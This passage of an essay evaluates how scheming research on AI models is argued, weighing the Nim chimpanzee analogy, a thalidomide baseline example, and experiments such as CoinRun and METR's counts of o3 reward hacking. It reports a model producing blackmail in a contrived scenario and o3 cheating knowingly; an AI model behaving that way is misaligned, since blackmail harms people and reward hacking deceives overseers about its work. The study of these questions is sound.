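AI experiments are easier to repeat, which makes the comparison less damaging to AI research. Nobody could raise Washoe again with different trainers, but researchers with the same model and prompts can repeat an AI experiment thousands of times and change one detail at a time. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are good at releasing their code and data, so other people can find many of their mistakes.

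Prompting also affects the conclusion differently for Nim than for AI models. If trainers' cues produced Nim's signs, the signs were not evidence of language. If a contrived story leads a model to blackmail someone, the experiment still shows that the model can produce blackmail, and a real situation might resemble the story closely enough to produce it again. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such experiments show what models can do. They object to treating the results as evidence of how models tend to behave, and the analogy holds on that point.

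They also chose a famous failure as the source for their analogy. Someone defending early warnings could instead cite the obstetrician William McBride, whose short 1961 letter to the *Lancet* correctly linked the drug thalidomide to birth defects. Neither case shows whether claims about scheming are true, and Summerfield and colleagues do not infer that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. McBride's letter supports their advice, because he gave a baseline. He reported severe abnormalities in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with abnormalities of any kind in about 1.5 per cent of babies generally.

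By this standard, the boat race is an anecdote about one program, while CoinRun is a much better experiment. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved during training, and calculated how often a character that couldn't see the coin would reach it by accident. METR counted o3's cheating, varied its instructions and compared it with people. METR also wrote that o3 seemed "perfectly aware" that it was cheating, but o3's ten answers of "no" don't establish this. The counts are good evidence that o3 reward hacked, whether or not it was aware of anything.
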